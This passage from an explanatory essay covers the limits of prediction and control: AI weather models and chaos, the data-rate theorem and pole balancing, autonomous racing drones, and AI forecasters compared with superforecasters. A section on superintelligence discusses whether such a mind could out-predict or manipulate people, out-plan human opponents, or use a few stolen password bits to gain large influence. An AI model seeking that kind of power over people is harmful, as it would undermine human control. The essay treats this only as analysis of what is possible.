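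Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather to separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in GraphCast. They accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they adjusted GraphCast instead.

| Changes accepted to the starting conditions | Reduction in GraphCast's error | Reduction in Pangu-Weather's error |
|---|---|---|
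| Any that helped GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that helped both models | 31% | 21% |

The second row better indicates how much of the error came from the starting data, though the two models were trained on the same reconstruction of the weather and may share some of its mistakes. By the logarithmic rule, reducing the error by 21% to 31% extends the forecast range by between a third and a half of a doubling time. If errors double every day and a half, the gain is roughly 12 to 19 hours, far less than the weeks that the first study appeared to show were possible.

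Vonich and Hakim write that they too are now less sure that the 30-day forecasts were evidence of a longer limit, because the daily adjustments, which had the most freedom to fit the past, were successful. They don't know where real correction ends and overfitting begins.

### Why AI models lack the butterfly effect

AI models are also a doubtful guide to the atmosphere's limit because they miss the rapid growth of very small differences. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared groups of forecasts that started with slightly different winds and temperatures, then made the starting differences smaller and smaller. In ICON, a traditional physics-based model, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each reduction gained less time than the one before, as Lorenz described. In the AI models, differences of every size grew at about the same rate, so each reduction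 would gain about as much time as the one before.

They traced this to the training data. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest features of the atmosphere, and most networks learn from snapshots that are hours apart. To test the idea, they trained networks of the same design on different amounts of detail from the Lorenz 96 equations, in which eight slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale weather.

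Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. In networks given every variable at every time step, tiny differences grew very quickly, much as they do in the equations. But the error in their forecasts of the slow variables was about seven times as large.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small features on large ones. It doesn't track the small features individually, so it doesn't pick up their fast-growing errors. In the Lorenz 96 experiment, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in such a network than in the full equations.

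Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the one with one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days, and small differences grow much faster in it. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times a day, so other errors can build up as well. It also produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain.

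Another result suggests that the networks have learned a smoother version of the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained some networks to run backward, from today's weather to yesterday's, and these networks gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past. The equations of physics can't do this in practice. Friction smooths out small differences as time moves forward, so running the equations in reverse makes those differences grow rapidly.

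In their June paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested that small features might have only a weak effect on large ones in the real atmosphere. If so, AI models would not be wrong to lack the butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 experiment shows that a network can lack the effect even when the system it learned from has it. An AI model's behavior therefore can't show whether the atmosphere has a final limit. Physics-based models suggest that it does, but they have known faults of their own.

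The experiment is also a case where more data made forecasts worse. By Good's theorem, this can't happen to an ideal agent, which could always ignore the extra detail. The networks did not reliably ignore it, so the quality of their forecasts depended partly on people choosing what to leave out of the training data.

However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI models did poorly at forecasting unprecedented extremes, and they ask whether leaving out small-scale physics is part of the reason.

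### Does chaos put a ceiling on superintelligence?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that no real mind could come close to this, even with unlimited memory and computing power.

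Heninger and Johnson argue that some uncertainty always remains. Instruments have limited precision, theories hold only under the conditions where people have tested them, calculations involve rounding, and outside forces interfere. Heat and quantum effects add randomness at the smallest scales. In a chaotic system, these small uncertainties grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Reducing them extends the forecast only logarithmically, so a superintelligence could predict somewhat farther ahead than people can, but not indefinitely. They conclude that intelligence becomes much less useful for planning where it can't improve predictions.

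Weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace. One guess is that the computing power behind them has grown exponentially, while forecasting gets exponentially harder with each extra day ahead.

The argument allows for some kinds of prediction. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on a particular day next July, but the average for July is easy to predict. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than people do and find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages themselves change unpredictably.

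They also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If this makes some human behavior impossible to predict, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people. They say nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties in this way.

The evidence on weather supports the part of the argument about prediction. Even a perfect model with almost perfect measurements would extend forecasts to about 17 days in the mid-latitudes, less than twice as far as today. This evidence gives much weaker support for a ceiling on what a superintelligence could achieve.

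In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considers earlier versions of the argument by Anderson and Lawrence. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world has to use exponentially more resources to consider a rapidly growing number of possibilities, so extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit. Sotala uses the weather as an example, because forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary.

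Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and a more capable mind might be able to predict other subjects that look unpredictable now.

Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility. But an AI could keep revising its plans, and do so faster than its human opponents. Expert game players can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but they beat novices because they respond better to whatever happens.

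Other critics have replied that an agent can often avoid the chaotic parts of a problem. In an example from Heninger's own account of pinball, professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them, rather than trying to predict a long series of bounces. The 12-bounce limit applies to these players too, but it hardly affects their scores.

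An agent can also prepare for several outcomes at once. People forecast the weather, but they also build roofs, store grain and buy insurance, which help even when nobody knows when the next storm will come. One critic observed that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who have achieved a great deal in a world full of chaotic systems. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence could do little more would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable, which chaos theory doesn't establish.

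A superintelligence competing with people would also need only to predict better than they do, and a forecaster that can see slightly farther ahead can be much more accurate at shorter range. Suppose errors in a hurricane's forecast position double every day and a half. One forecaster is off by 300 kilometers at five days, while another, whose starting data are ten times better, is off by 30. The second forecaster's error would reach 300 kilometers at ten days, a gain of just five days, but at five days it could warn a much shorter stretch of coast. If Lorenz was right, the second forecaster's smaller errors would grow faster at first, so its advantage would be less than tenfold.

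An agent may be able to control a system even if it can't predict the system far ahead. A slight push on a pinball before one bounce greatly changes its path after the next few, so a player with a magnet under the table could guide the ball with very little force. The sensitivity that makes long forecasts fail also makes a system easier to steer for someone who can keep watching it and knows how it will respond.

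This would be much harder with the weather. To choose a push that sends a hurricane out to sea, an agent would have to predict the effect of the push, which it could do only within the prediction horizon. It would then have to keep measuring and pushing, because errors would start to grow again as soon as it stopped. A rival could also cancel its pushes with others. Controlling even a pinball this way takes a steady supply of new information, at a rate that depends on how fast the errors grow.

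## How much information it takes to balance a pendulum

A pendulum balanced upside down needs constant correction. Engineers have worked out how many bits of information per second it takes to keep one upright, and the number is surprisingly small.

Suppose a light rod one meter long has a heavy ball at the top and a hinge at the bottom, and the hinge sits on a cart. A computer, the controller, watches the ball through a camera and moves the cart left or right to stop the ball from falling. This is feedback control: the controller measures, acts, and then measures the result. When the rod is nearly vertical, gravity makes the tilt θ accelerate in proportion to its size:

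θ″ = (g/l) θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the rod. Every solution is the sum of a part that grows as e^(λt) and a part that shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ = √(g/l). For a one-meter rod, λ is √9.81, or about 3.1 per second, so the growing part doubles every 0.22 seconds.

### The data-rate theorem

The controller can ignore the shrinking part, which disappears by itself. Suppose the growing part could be anywhere in a range two degrees wide. After 0.22 seconds, the range is four degrees wide. Moving the cart can't narrow it, because a push shifts every possible tilt in the range by the same amount. But one bit that identifies the correct half of the range brings it back to two degrees. The controller therefore needs a new bit every 0.22 seconds.

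More generally, a range of width w grows to w e^(λt) after t seconds, and R bits per second can divide it into 2^(Rt) equal parts. The controller can keep its uncertainty from growing only if 2^(Rt) is at least e^(λt), which means

R ≥ λ / ln 2 = 3.13 / 0.693 ≈ 4.5 bits per second

This is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions to several groups, including Tatikonda and Mitter. It credits versions for systems with random disturbances to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter. If a system has several growing parts, their required data rates add up. A controller that balances a one-meter pole and a separate 25-centimeter pole needs 4.5 bits per second for the first and 9 for the second.

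A high-definition camera that takes 30 frames per second produces about 1.5 billion bits per second before compression, over 300 million times the minimum of 4.5 bits per second for the one-meter pole. Even compressed video usually takes millions of bits per second. A program at the camera could discard nearly all of this if it picked out the right 4.5 bits each second.

The theorem assumes that every bit arrives correctly. Over a noisy line, an average rate above 4.5 bits per second is not enough. Shannon's codes remove errors by spreading a message over a long block of symbols, but the pole may fall before the block is complete. Each uncorrected mistake doubles in size every 0.22 seconds, so to keep the average squared error bounded, the chance that a bit is still wrong has to fall by more than a factor of four over each such interval. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity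 for stabilization* gives the precise condition and shows that each growing part of a system needs its own reliable stream of messages.

### What extra data can improve

At exactly 4.5 bits per second, the controller can only keep its uncertainty from growing, and any gust of wind would permanently increase it. A higher data rate lets the controller recover from gusts and hold the pole more precisely.

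Suppose a message arrives every 0.22 seconds, and gusts between messages can widen the range of possible tilts by one degree. If each message contains n bits, the range just before the next message settles at 1/(1 − 2^(1−n)) degrees.

| Bits per message | Bits per second | Range of possible tilts before the next message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 9 | 2 degrees |
| 3 | 14 | 1.33 degrees |
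| 4 | 18 | 1.14 degrees |
| 10 | 45 | 1.002 degrees |
| 50 million | 226 million | 1 degree |

The controller needs at least two bits per message to keep the pendulum upright. Beyond ten bits, more detail in each message barely helps, because the remaining uncertainty comes from gusts that struck after the camera took its picture. More frequent pictures would help only if the controller could also respond to them sooner.

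Better data doesn't make the cart faster or its track longer. People who balance a pole on a fingertip have similar physical limits. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* estimates that one person could recover from a tilt of up to about 10 degrees, and another from up to about 20. The pole also falls if the person's arm becomes fully extended or their fingertip hits their chest.

### A test on a real pendulum

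*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) reports what it describes as the first practical test of the data-rate theorem. The experiment used an 18-centimeter plywood pendulum, which two small propellers pushed left or right. The pendulum's tilt grew exponentially at a rate of 7.32 per second, so by the theorem, balancing it required at least 10.56 bits per second.

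The pendulum stayed up with messages that contained only 8.66 bits per second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the timing of the messages also carried information. The sensor checked the pendulum every 0.003 seconds but sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted by a set amount. The arrival of a message therefore showed how large the error was, and a single bit in the message could give its direction. When no message arrived, that showed the error was still small.

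This worked only when the messages arrived quickly. With delays of up to 0.006 seconds, one bit per message was enough. With random delays of up to 0.015 seconds, the controller could not determine exactly when the sensor had sent a message, and each message needed seven bits. *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018) also reports that balancing a simulated pendulum on a cart took fewer bits than the theorem's figure when delays were short.

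### Delay

During a lag of 0.2 seconds between measuring the tilt and correcting it, an error in the one-meter pole grows by a factor of e^(3.13 × 0.2), or about 1.9. A constant lag doesn't raise the minimum data rate, because the controller can calculate what its own pushes have done since the last measurement. But it can't correct for a gust it hasn't yet detected. With the gusts in the table above, even a perfect camera that took pictures continuously would leave a range of about 0.9 degrees. Halving the lag to 0.1 seconds would cut this to less than 0.4 degrees.

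Shorter poles fall faster, so they need more bits and suffer more from the same lag.

| Length of pole | Growth rate per second | Minimum bits per second | Growth of an error in 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 meters | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.4-fold |
| 1 meter | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.9-fold |
| 25 centimeters | 6.3 | 9.0 | 3.5-fold |
| 10 centimeters | 9.9 | 14.3 | 7.2-fold |

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that the quantity in the last column also limits how well any controller in the paper's model can cope with measurement errors. If the camera's reading of the ball's position wobbles slightly, then at some frequency of wobble the ball will move at least e^(λτ) times as much as the reading does, where τ is the lag. For the one-meter pole, this minimum ratio is 1.9. Better programming can reduce the ratio to this minimum but not below it.

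Where a person or camera looks can matter more than the lag. If only the middle of the pole is visible, the hand's movement and the pole's tilt can cancel, so that this point looks still while the pole is falling. A sharper picture of the midpoint would not fix this. By Leong and Doyle's formula, watching only the midpoint of the one-meter pole raises the minimum amplification from 1.9 to about 11, while watching the top of a pole half as long gives only 2.4. Leong and Doyle suggest trying this with an extendable pointer and a cap whose brim hides the top.

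### Bode's integral

A controller can do better than these limits at some frequencies only by doing worse at others. The engineer Hendrik Bode found this trade-off in the 1940s. In Leong and Doyle's version for measurement errors, a weighted average of the logarithm of the amplification over all frequencies is at least λτ. They call the trade-off the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. In their model of a person balancing a stick, the controller amplifies errors most at one to two cycles per second, which is also how fast people's sticks sway in experiments.

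Another version covers disturbances such as gusts. Let S(f) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a gust that repeats f times per second. A value below 1 means that the controller suppresses the gust, and a value above 1 means that it makes the effect worse. For controllers whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, as real motors' responses do,

2 ∫ log₂ S(f) df = λ / ln 2

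where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upward. The right side is the minimum data rate again, 4.5 bits per second for the one-meter pole. For a pendulum that hangs downward it would be zero, so on this logarithmic scale suppression and amplification would balance exactly. For an upright one, there has to be more amplification than suppression.

Suppose the controller cuts the effect of all gusts slower than one per second to a tenth. If it can respond to gusts at up to five per second, it has to amplify the effect of those between one and five per second by an average factor of 2.6. If slower motors limit it to three per second, the average rises to 6.9. Designers therefore try to put the amplification at frequencies where gusts are rare. Better data about which gusts are common would help them choose those frequencies, but wouldn't change the total amplification.

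### People balancing virtual sticks

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, measured how much delay impairs balancing by asking 27 people to balance a stick on a computer screen with a mouse. When the stick vanished for half a second and then reappeared, people took an average of 0.27 seconds to react. They took 0.23 seconds when they only had to press a button after a flash of light.

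The equipment added another 0.12 seconds. About 0.05 seconds of this came from a filter that smoothed the noisy signal from the mouse. Kovacs and colleagues then added further delays of up to 0.3 seconds and looked for the shortest stick each person could balance for 20 seconds.

In theory, someone who pushes in proportion to the tilt and its speed, as they were one delay earlier, can't balance a uniform stick shorter than

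L = ¾ g τ²

With a delay of 0.39 seconds, the average before any delay was added, the formula gives a minimum length of 1.1 meters. With the longest added delay, it gives 3.5 meters. The measured lengths fitted a curve of the formula's shape well for 21 of the 27 people, but everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in judging the stick's motion and in moving the hand. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a 10% error in the response to the tilt raises the minimum length from about 0.7 to 1.7 meters.

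A sharper screen would not have helped, because one pixel corresponded to about 0.003 degrees of tilt for a five-meter stick, while people working at their limit let the stick tilt by about one degree. Removing the equipment's delay would have helped, halving the minimum length to 0.54 meters according to the formula.

At the shortest length the formula allows, an error grows about fourfold during the delay. Unlike Leong and Doyle's bound, this limit applies only to a particular strategy, because a controller that remembers its own pushes and predicts their effects could balance a shorter stick. But for people who use the simpler strategy, delay is probably a tighter limit than the number of bits they can process. People select outcomes at about ten bits per second in tasks such as typing. By the data-rate theorem, that rate would be enough to balance a pole 20 centimeters long with a weight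 at the top. With a reaction time of 0.27 seconds, the simpler strategy fails at 36 centimeters.

### Racing drones

Drone racing shows how well machines can perform with short delays and well-chosen data. Human pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. In 2016, the fastest autonomous drone at an early academic competition reached 0.6 meters per second. By 2019, the record in such races was 9.2 meters per second, still slower than human pilots.

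Swift, an autonomous drone described in 2023, was the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. It reached about 22 meters per second on an indoor track. But its training relied on a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone's position with cameras around the room.

In *MonoRace* (2026), Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology describe a drone that needs no such help. At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, it had only a forward-facing camera and sensors that measured its acceleration and rotation. It reached 28.2 meters per second, or 102 kilometers per hour, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best official time in the tournament was 16.59 seconds for two laps, while the best that any of the three champions recorded was 19.71. (The organizers list no finishing time for the pilots in their races against it, and none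 for either side in the final, so it didn't win every race on time.)

At that top speed, a drone covers 7.6 meters in the 0.27 seconds people took to react to the virtual stick. The gates were 1.5 meters wide. MonoRace sends 500 commands per second directly to its motors and can take them from zero to full power in 0.002 seconds.

The drone also discards most of its data early. Its camera takes 90 pictures per second, each of about half a million pixels. Before each picture arrives, the drone predicts where the gates will appear, and it then processes only a window covering 29% of the picture. This finds 36% more gate corners than shrinking the whole picture to the same size, because distant gates stay sharp. The drone calculates its position from the corners. A small neural network, with three layers of 64 units, then turns the drone's estimated position and motion into motor commands.

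The drone could lose even more data than this and keep flying. It still completed the track when interference from a loose cable corrupted half of its pictures. On a flight with three quarters of them corrupted, it flew more than 25 meters without a usable picture and passed through one gate before it hit the next. During such gaps, it relied on its motion sensors.

Wrong data did more harm than missing data. In sharp turns, the accelerometer exceeded its range and its readings had extreme errors. One version of the controller crashed on two of four flights when it used these readings. When it replaced them with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, it completed all three remaining flights. These are very few flights, but recordings of the crashes showed that the corrected estimates would have followed the drone's true path.

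*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a competing entry that won podium places, with a top speed of 43 kilometers per hour in the main time trial and 59 in a straight-line race. The organizers supplied the drones, so the teams had the same camera. MonoRace's advantage therefore came mainly from software, which means there was a lot of room to use the same camera stream better.

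MonoRace's camera could see other drones, but its software looked only for gates, so when four drones raced at once, MonoRace flew into another drone and finished third.

### A limit on each bit

The data-rate theorem applies to systems whose errors grow at a steady rate. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd derive a limit for systems of any kind. They measure control by how much it lowers the entropy of a system's state.

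Some actions do this without any information. A hand brake brings a car to rest whatever its speed, so pulling it removes uncertainty about the speed. Engineers call acting without looking open-loop control, and acting on a measurement closed-loop control. If X is the system's state and C is the action, chosen after a measurement, then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy with the measurement, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without one, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit observed therefore removes at most one extra bit of entropy.

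Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make the switch any more predictable. If it looks first, it can make sure the switch ends up off, so one observed bit removes one bit of entropy. If there were a reset button that turned the switch off from either position, the controller could remove that bit of entropy without looking.

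The proof has two steps. First, the measurement lowers the average uncertainty about the state by I(X;C) bits. Second, the controller acts, which can remove at most ΔH_open more. This is because, as Touchette and Lloyd point out in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a controller that has seen the measurement is in the same position as one that acts without looking but starts with less uncertainty. The second step holds in every case only if ΔH_open is the largest reduction that acting blindly could achieve from any starting uncertainty, not only the actual one.

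For the upright pole, uncertainty about the growing part of the tilt rises by one bit every 0.22 seconds, and no push chosen without information about the tilt can prevent this. ΔH_open is therefore −1 bit over that time, and the controller needs at least one bit of information every 0.22 seconds to keep the uncertainty from rising. The data-rate theorem gives the same minimum. Touchette and Lloyd apply the same reasoning to chaotic systems, and for the pinball table it gives at least 2.3 bits per bounce.

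The bound covers a single action. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that when a controller acts repeatedly, only information it couldn't have worked out from its earlier actions lowers the entropy further. Two pictures of the pole taken a thousandth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the second adds very little new information, however many bits it contains.

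### How 50 bits can unlock a million

The researcher John Wentworth asked whether a similar limit applies to an agent's influence over the world. Suppose the agent receives a random goal G, makes an observation O and takes an action A. The action and the observation together determine an outcome Y. Wentworth measured influence by the largest possible mutual information between G and Y, which is how much someone could learn about the goal by looking at the outcome. He conjectured that observing N more bits could raise this maximum by at most N bits.

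A simple case fits the conjecture. Let A and O each be 0 or 1, and let Y be 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If O is random and the agent can't see it, Y is random whatever the agent does, so the agent has no influence. If the agent can see O, it can produce whichever value of Y its goal requires, so one observed bit gives it one bit of influence.

But the conjecture is false. Suppose O is a random 50-bit password, and the agent's action is a guess at the password plus a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero if it's wrong. An agent that has seen the password has a million bits of influence, while one that hasn't has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing it, so its influence is about a billionth of a bit.

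| Bits of the password known | Chance of a correct guess | Approximate influence, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 40 | 1 in a thousand | 1,000 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 |

Each additional bit of the password doubles the agent's influence, so the last one is worth half a million bits.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because they measure how much uncertainty about a system's state the controller removes, while Wentworth measures how much choice the agent has among outcomes. An agent without the password gets an outcome of zero almost every time, so the password removes hardly any uncertainty, but it lets the agent choose any of 2^1,000,000 outcomes.

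A variation seems closer to contradicting the bound. Suppose the password protects a memory that holds a million random bits, and the right guess erases them all. Seeing 50 bits then lets the agent remove a million bits of entropy. The bound still holds, because erasing works like the reset button and doesn't require the agent to know what the memory contains. If the password happened to be the one the agent was going to type anyway, the agent could erase the memory without looking, so ΔH_open is a million bits and the bound allows a fall of up to 1,000,050. The bound is a strict limit for actions that only rearrange a system's possible states, such as flipping a switch, but it hardly restricts an agent that has a powerful action available and lacks only the information needed to use it.

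One critic objected that the agent needs to know the rules as well as the password. Someone who steals a rich player's login details in an online game can do a lot with them only because they already know how the game works. A full description of the rules could contain more bits than the password lets the agent control. But rules are often regular enough to state briefly. For example, the rule "if the password matches, copy the message" is the same length whether the message has ten bits or a million.

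A few bits can have such a large effect only if there is a suitable lock for them to open. Bank accounts, safes and computer systems have locks because people built them that way. The upright pole has nothing similar, and a controller that has balanced it for an hour still needs another 4.5 bits in the next second.

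## How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters

Equations can identify the few bits a controller needs each second to balance a pole, but no equation picks out the relevant bits of the day's news for someone forecasting an election. Researchers therefore look for signs of a limit by comparing forecasters with each other.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that computers left people far behind at chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters much less in most real-world tasks. In forecasting, they expect nearly all the remaining error to come from randomness in the events themselves. They are most confident about teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They leave open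 how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen.)

AI forecasters were clearly worse than the best human forecasters when the essay appeared. By the summer of 2026, two public comparisons showed no clear difference between them. The prediction implies this result, but the same result would occur if AI were on its way to surpassing human forecasters.

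### From news to a probability

Most AI forecasters are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. The model's knowledge stops at some date before its release, so other software has to supply recent news.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how two leading systems worked in late 2025. Cassi AI's system first broke a question into smaller ones and wrote search queries for them. If the question was whether a parliament would pass a budget by March, the smaller ones might be how many seats the government held and how often past budgets were late. The system then retrieved articles and kept only those that were recent and relevant. Several models each made a forecast, and another model used their reasoning to produce a final probability. xAI's system was much simpler. It gave one model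 the question and some search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the answers.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured what each step of their AI system contributes to its forecasts. The system, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten copies of a forecaster. Each copy searches the news independently and chooses its next query based on what it has already found. They tested the system on 498 questions also answered by superforecasters, who have some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

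| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| A language model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| The average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor looks up facts on which the ten forecasts disagree | 0.1125 |
| The full system, which also moves probabilities away from 50% | 0.1076 |
| The median superforecaster's answer to each question | 0.1110 |

The average of two different forecasts has a lower squared error than the two forecasts have on average. Suppose one forecast is 60% and the other is 80%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average to 0.10, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, their errors average to 0.50, and 70% scores 0.49. The combined forecast is better by 0.01 either way, which is a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts.

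A language model that simply read the ten forecasts and chose one did no better than a single forecast. Alur and colleagues found that models asked to combine forecasts give too much weight to unusual opinions. The supervisor worked better because it searched for new evidence on the points where the forecasts disagreed, and it overrode the average only when it was highly confident.

The last step corrects for the fact that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. The system converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by √3. This turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 95% into 99.4%. The correction improved the score more than the supervisor did, although it uses no new information about any event.

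The full system's lead over the superforecasters was too small to be statistically significant.

### Forecasting without search

Alur and colleagues also tested how much of this performance depends on fresh news. A simpler version of the system scored 0.123 on the 498 questions without search and 0.114 with it. When the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and used the weaker of two search services, the score was 0.122, hardly better than with no search. Poor search quality may explain why earlier studies found that search didn't help.

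Another explanation is that many of those studies gave the model the current price from a prediction market. People in these markets trade contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of roughly 36%. The price already reflects a lot of news. The results below are for 76 questions taken from prediction platforms.

| What the forecast was based on | Brier score |
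|---|---|
| A language model alone | 0.116 |
| A language model that saw the market price | 0.103 |
| The market price alone | 0.096 |
| A language model with search | 0.085 |
| A language model with search that saw the market price | 0.075 |

A model that was given the price but could not search made less accurate forecasts than the price itself.

In tests on past events, a search may turn up an article written after the outcome was known. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information this way. When they replaced the forecasts on every suspicious question with 50%, the Brier score rose by only about half a percent.

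The system also forecast questions in August 2025, before anyone knew the answers. On the 64 questions that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The result without search was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, because it made confident forecasts from outdated information. Outdated information was probably less of a problem on the 498 older questions, many of which concerned events soon after the models' training data ended.

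These systems need a real-time stream of news, but they read only a few dozen of the many thousands of articles that appear each day and reduce them to a single probability.

### ForecastBench

Most of those test questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Entrants can use any tools.

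The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05, where lower is better.

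In January 2026, the best AI systems' overall Brier score was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters'. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected the best AI systems to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was about four months before the central estimate for reaching parity. The best system was Cassi AI's, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market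 questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions in preliminary results.

A high p-value means the data can't distinguish the two forecasters' skill, which doesn't prove they are equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warns that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

### Old scores and solitary forecasters

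Good Judgment, the strongest critic of the comparison, sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores are two years old. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and randomized trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals.

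The AIA Forecaster answered the same questions as the 2024 superforecasters and scored about the same, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. But that test can't show how well a team would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by early December.

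Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Computers have an obvious advantage on questions that require looking up a long series of numbers. Market questions are supposed to require more judgment, but Good Judgment notes that they include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which some superforecasters made similar points. One added that with so many AI systems entering, one of them would eventually beat the human score by luck.

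### FutureEval

A second comparison avoids several of these problems. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament series, now called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions over the same period. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half.

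Metaculus scores a yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Dividing the score by 100 ln 2, or about 69, converts it to bits, which measure how much more surprising the outcomes were under the bots' forecasts than under the professionals'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season in which both teams took part.

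| Season | Bot team's average score | Extra surprise for the bots, in bits per question |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 0.16 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 0.13 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 0.26 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 0.29 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.02 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.004 |

In the spring of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. A gambler using the Kelly criterion, at odds with no bookmaker's margin, would have gained 0.29 more doublings of wealth per question by betting on the professionals' probabilities than on the bots'. By the summer of 2026, the professionals' advantage had almost disappeared.

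The summer gap was far from significant (p = 0.935), which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could still be noticeably better. The professionals also did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, because the extra ones were weaker, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

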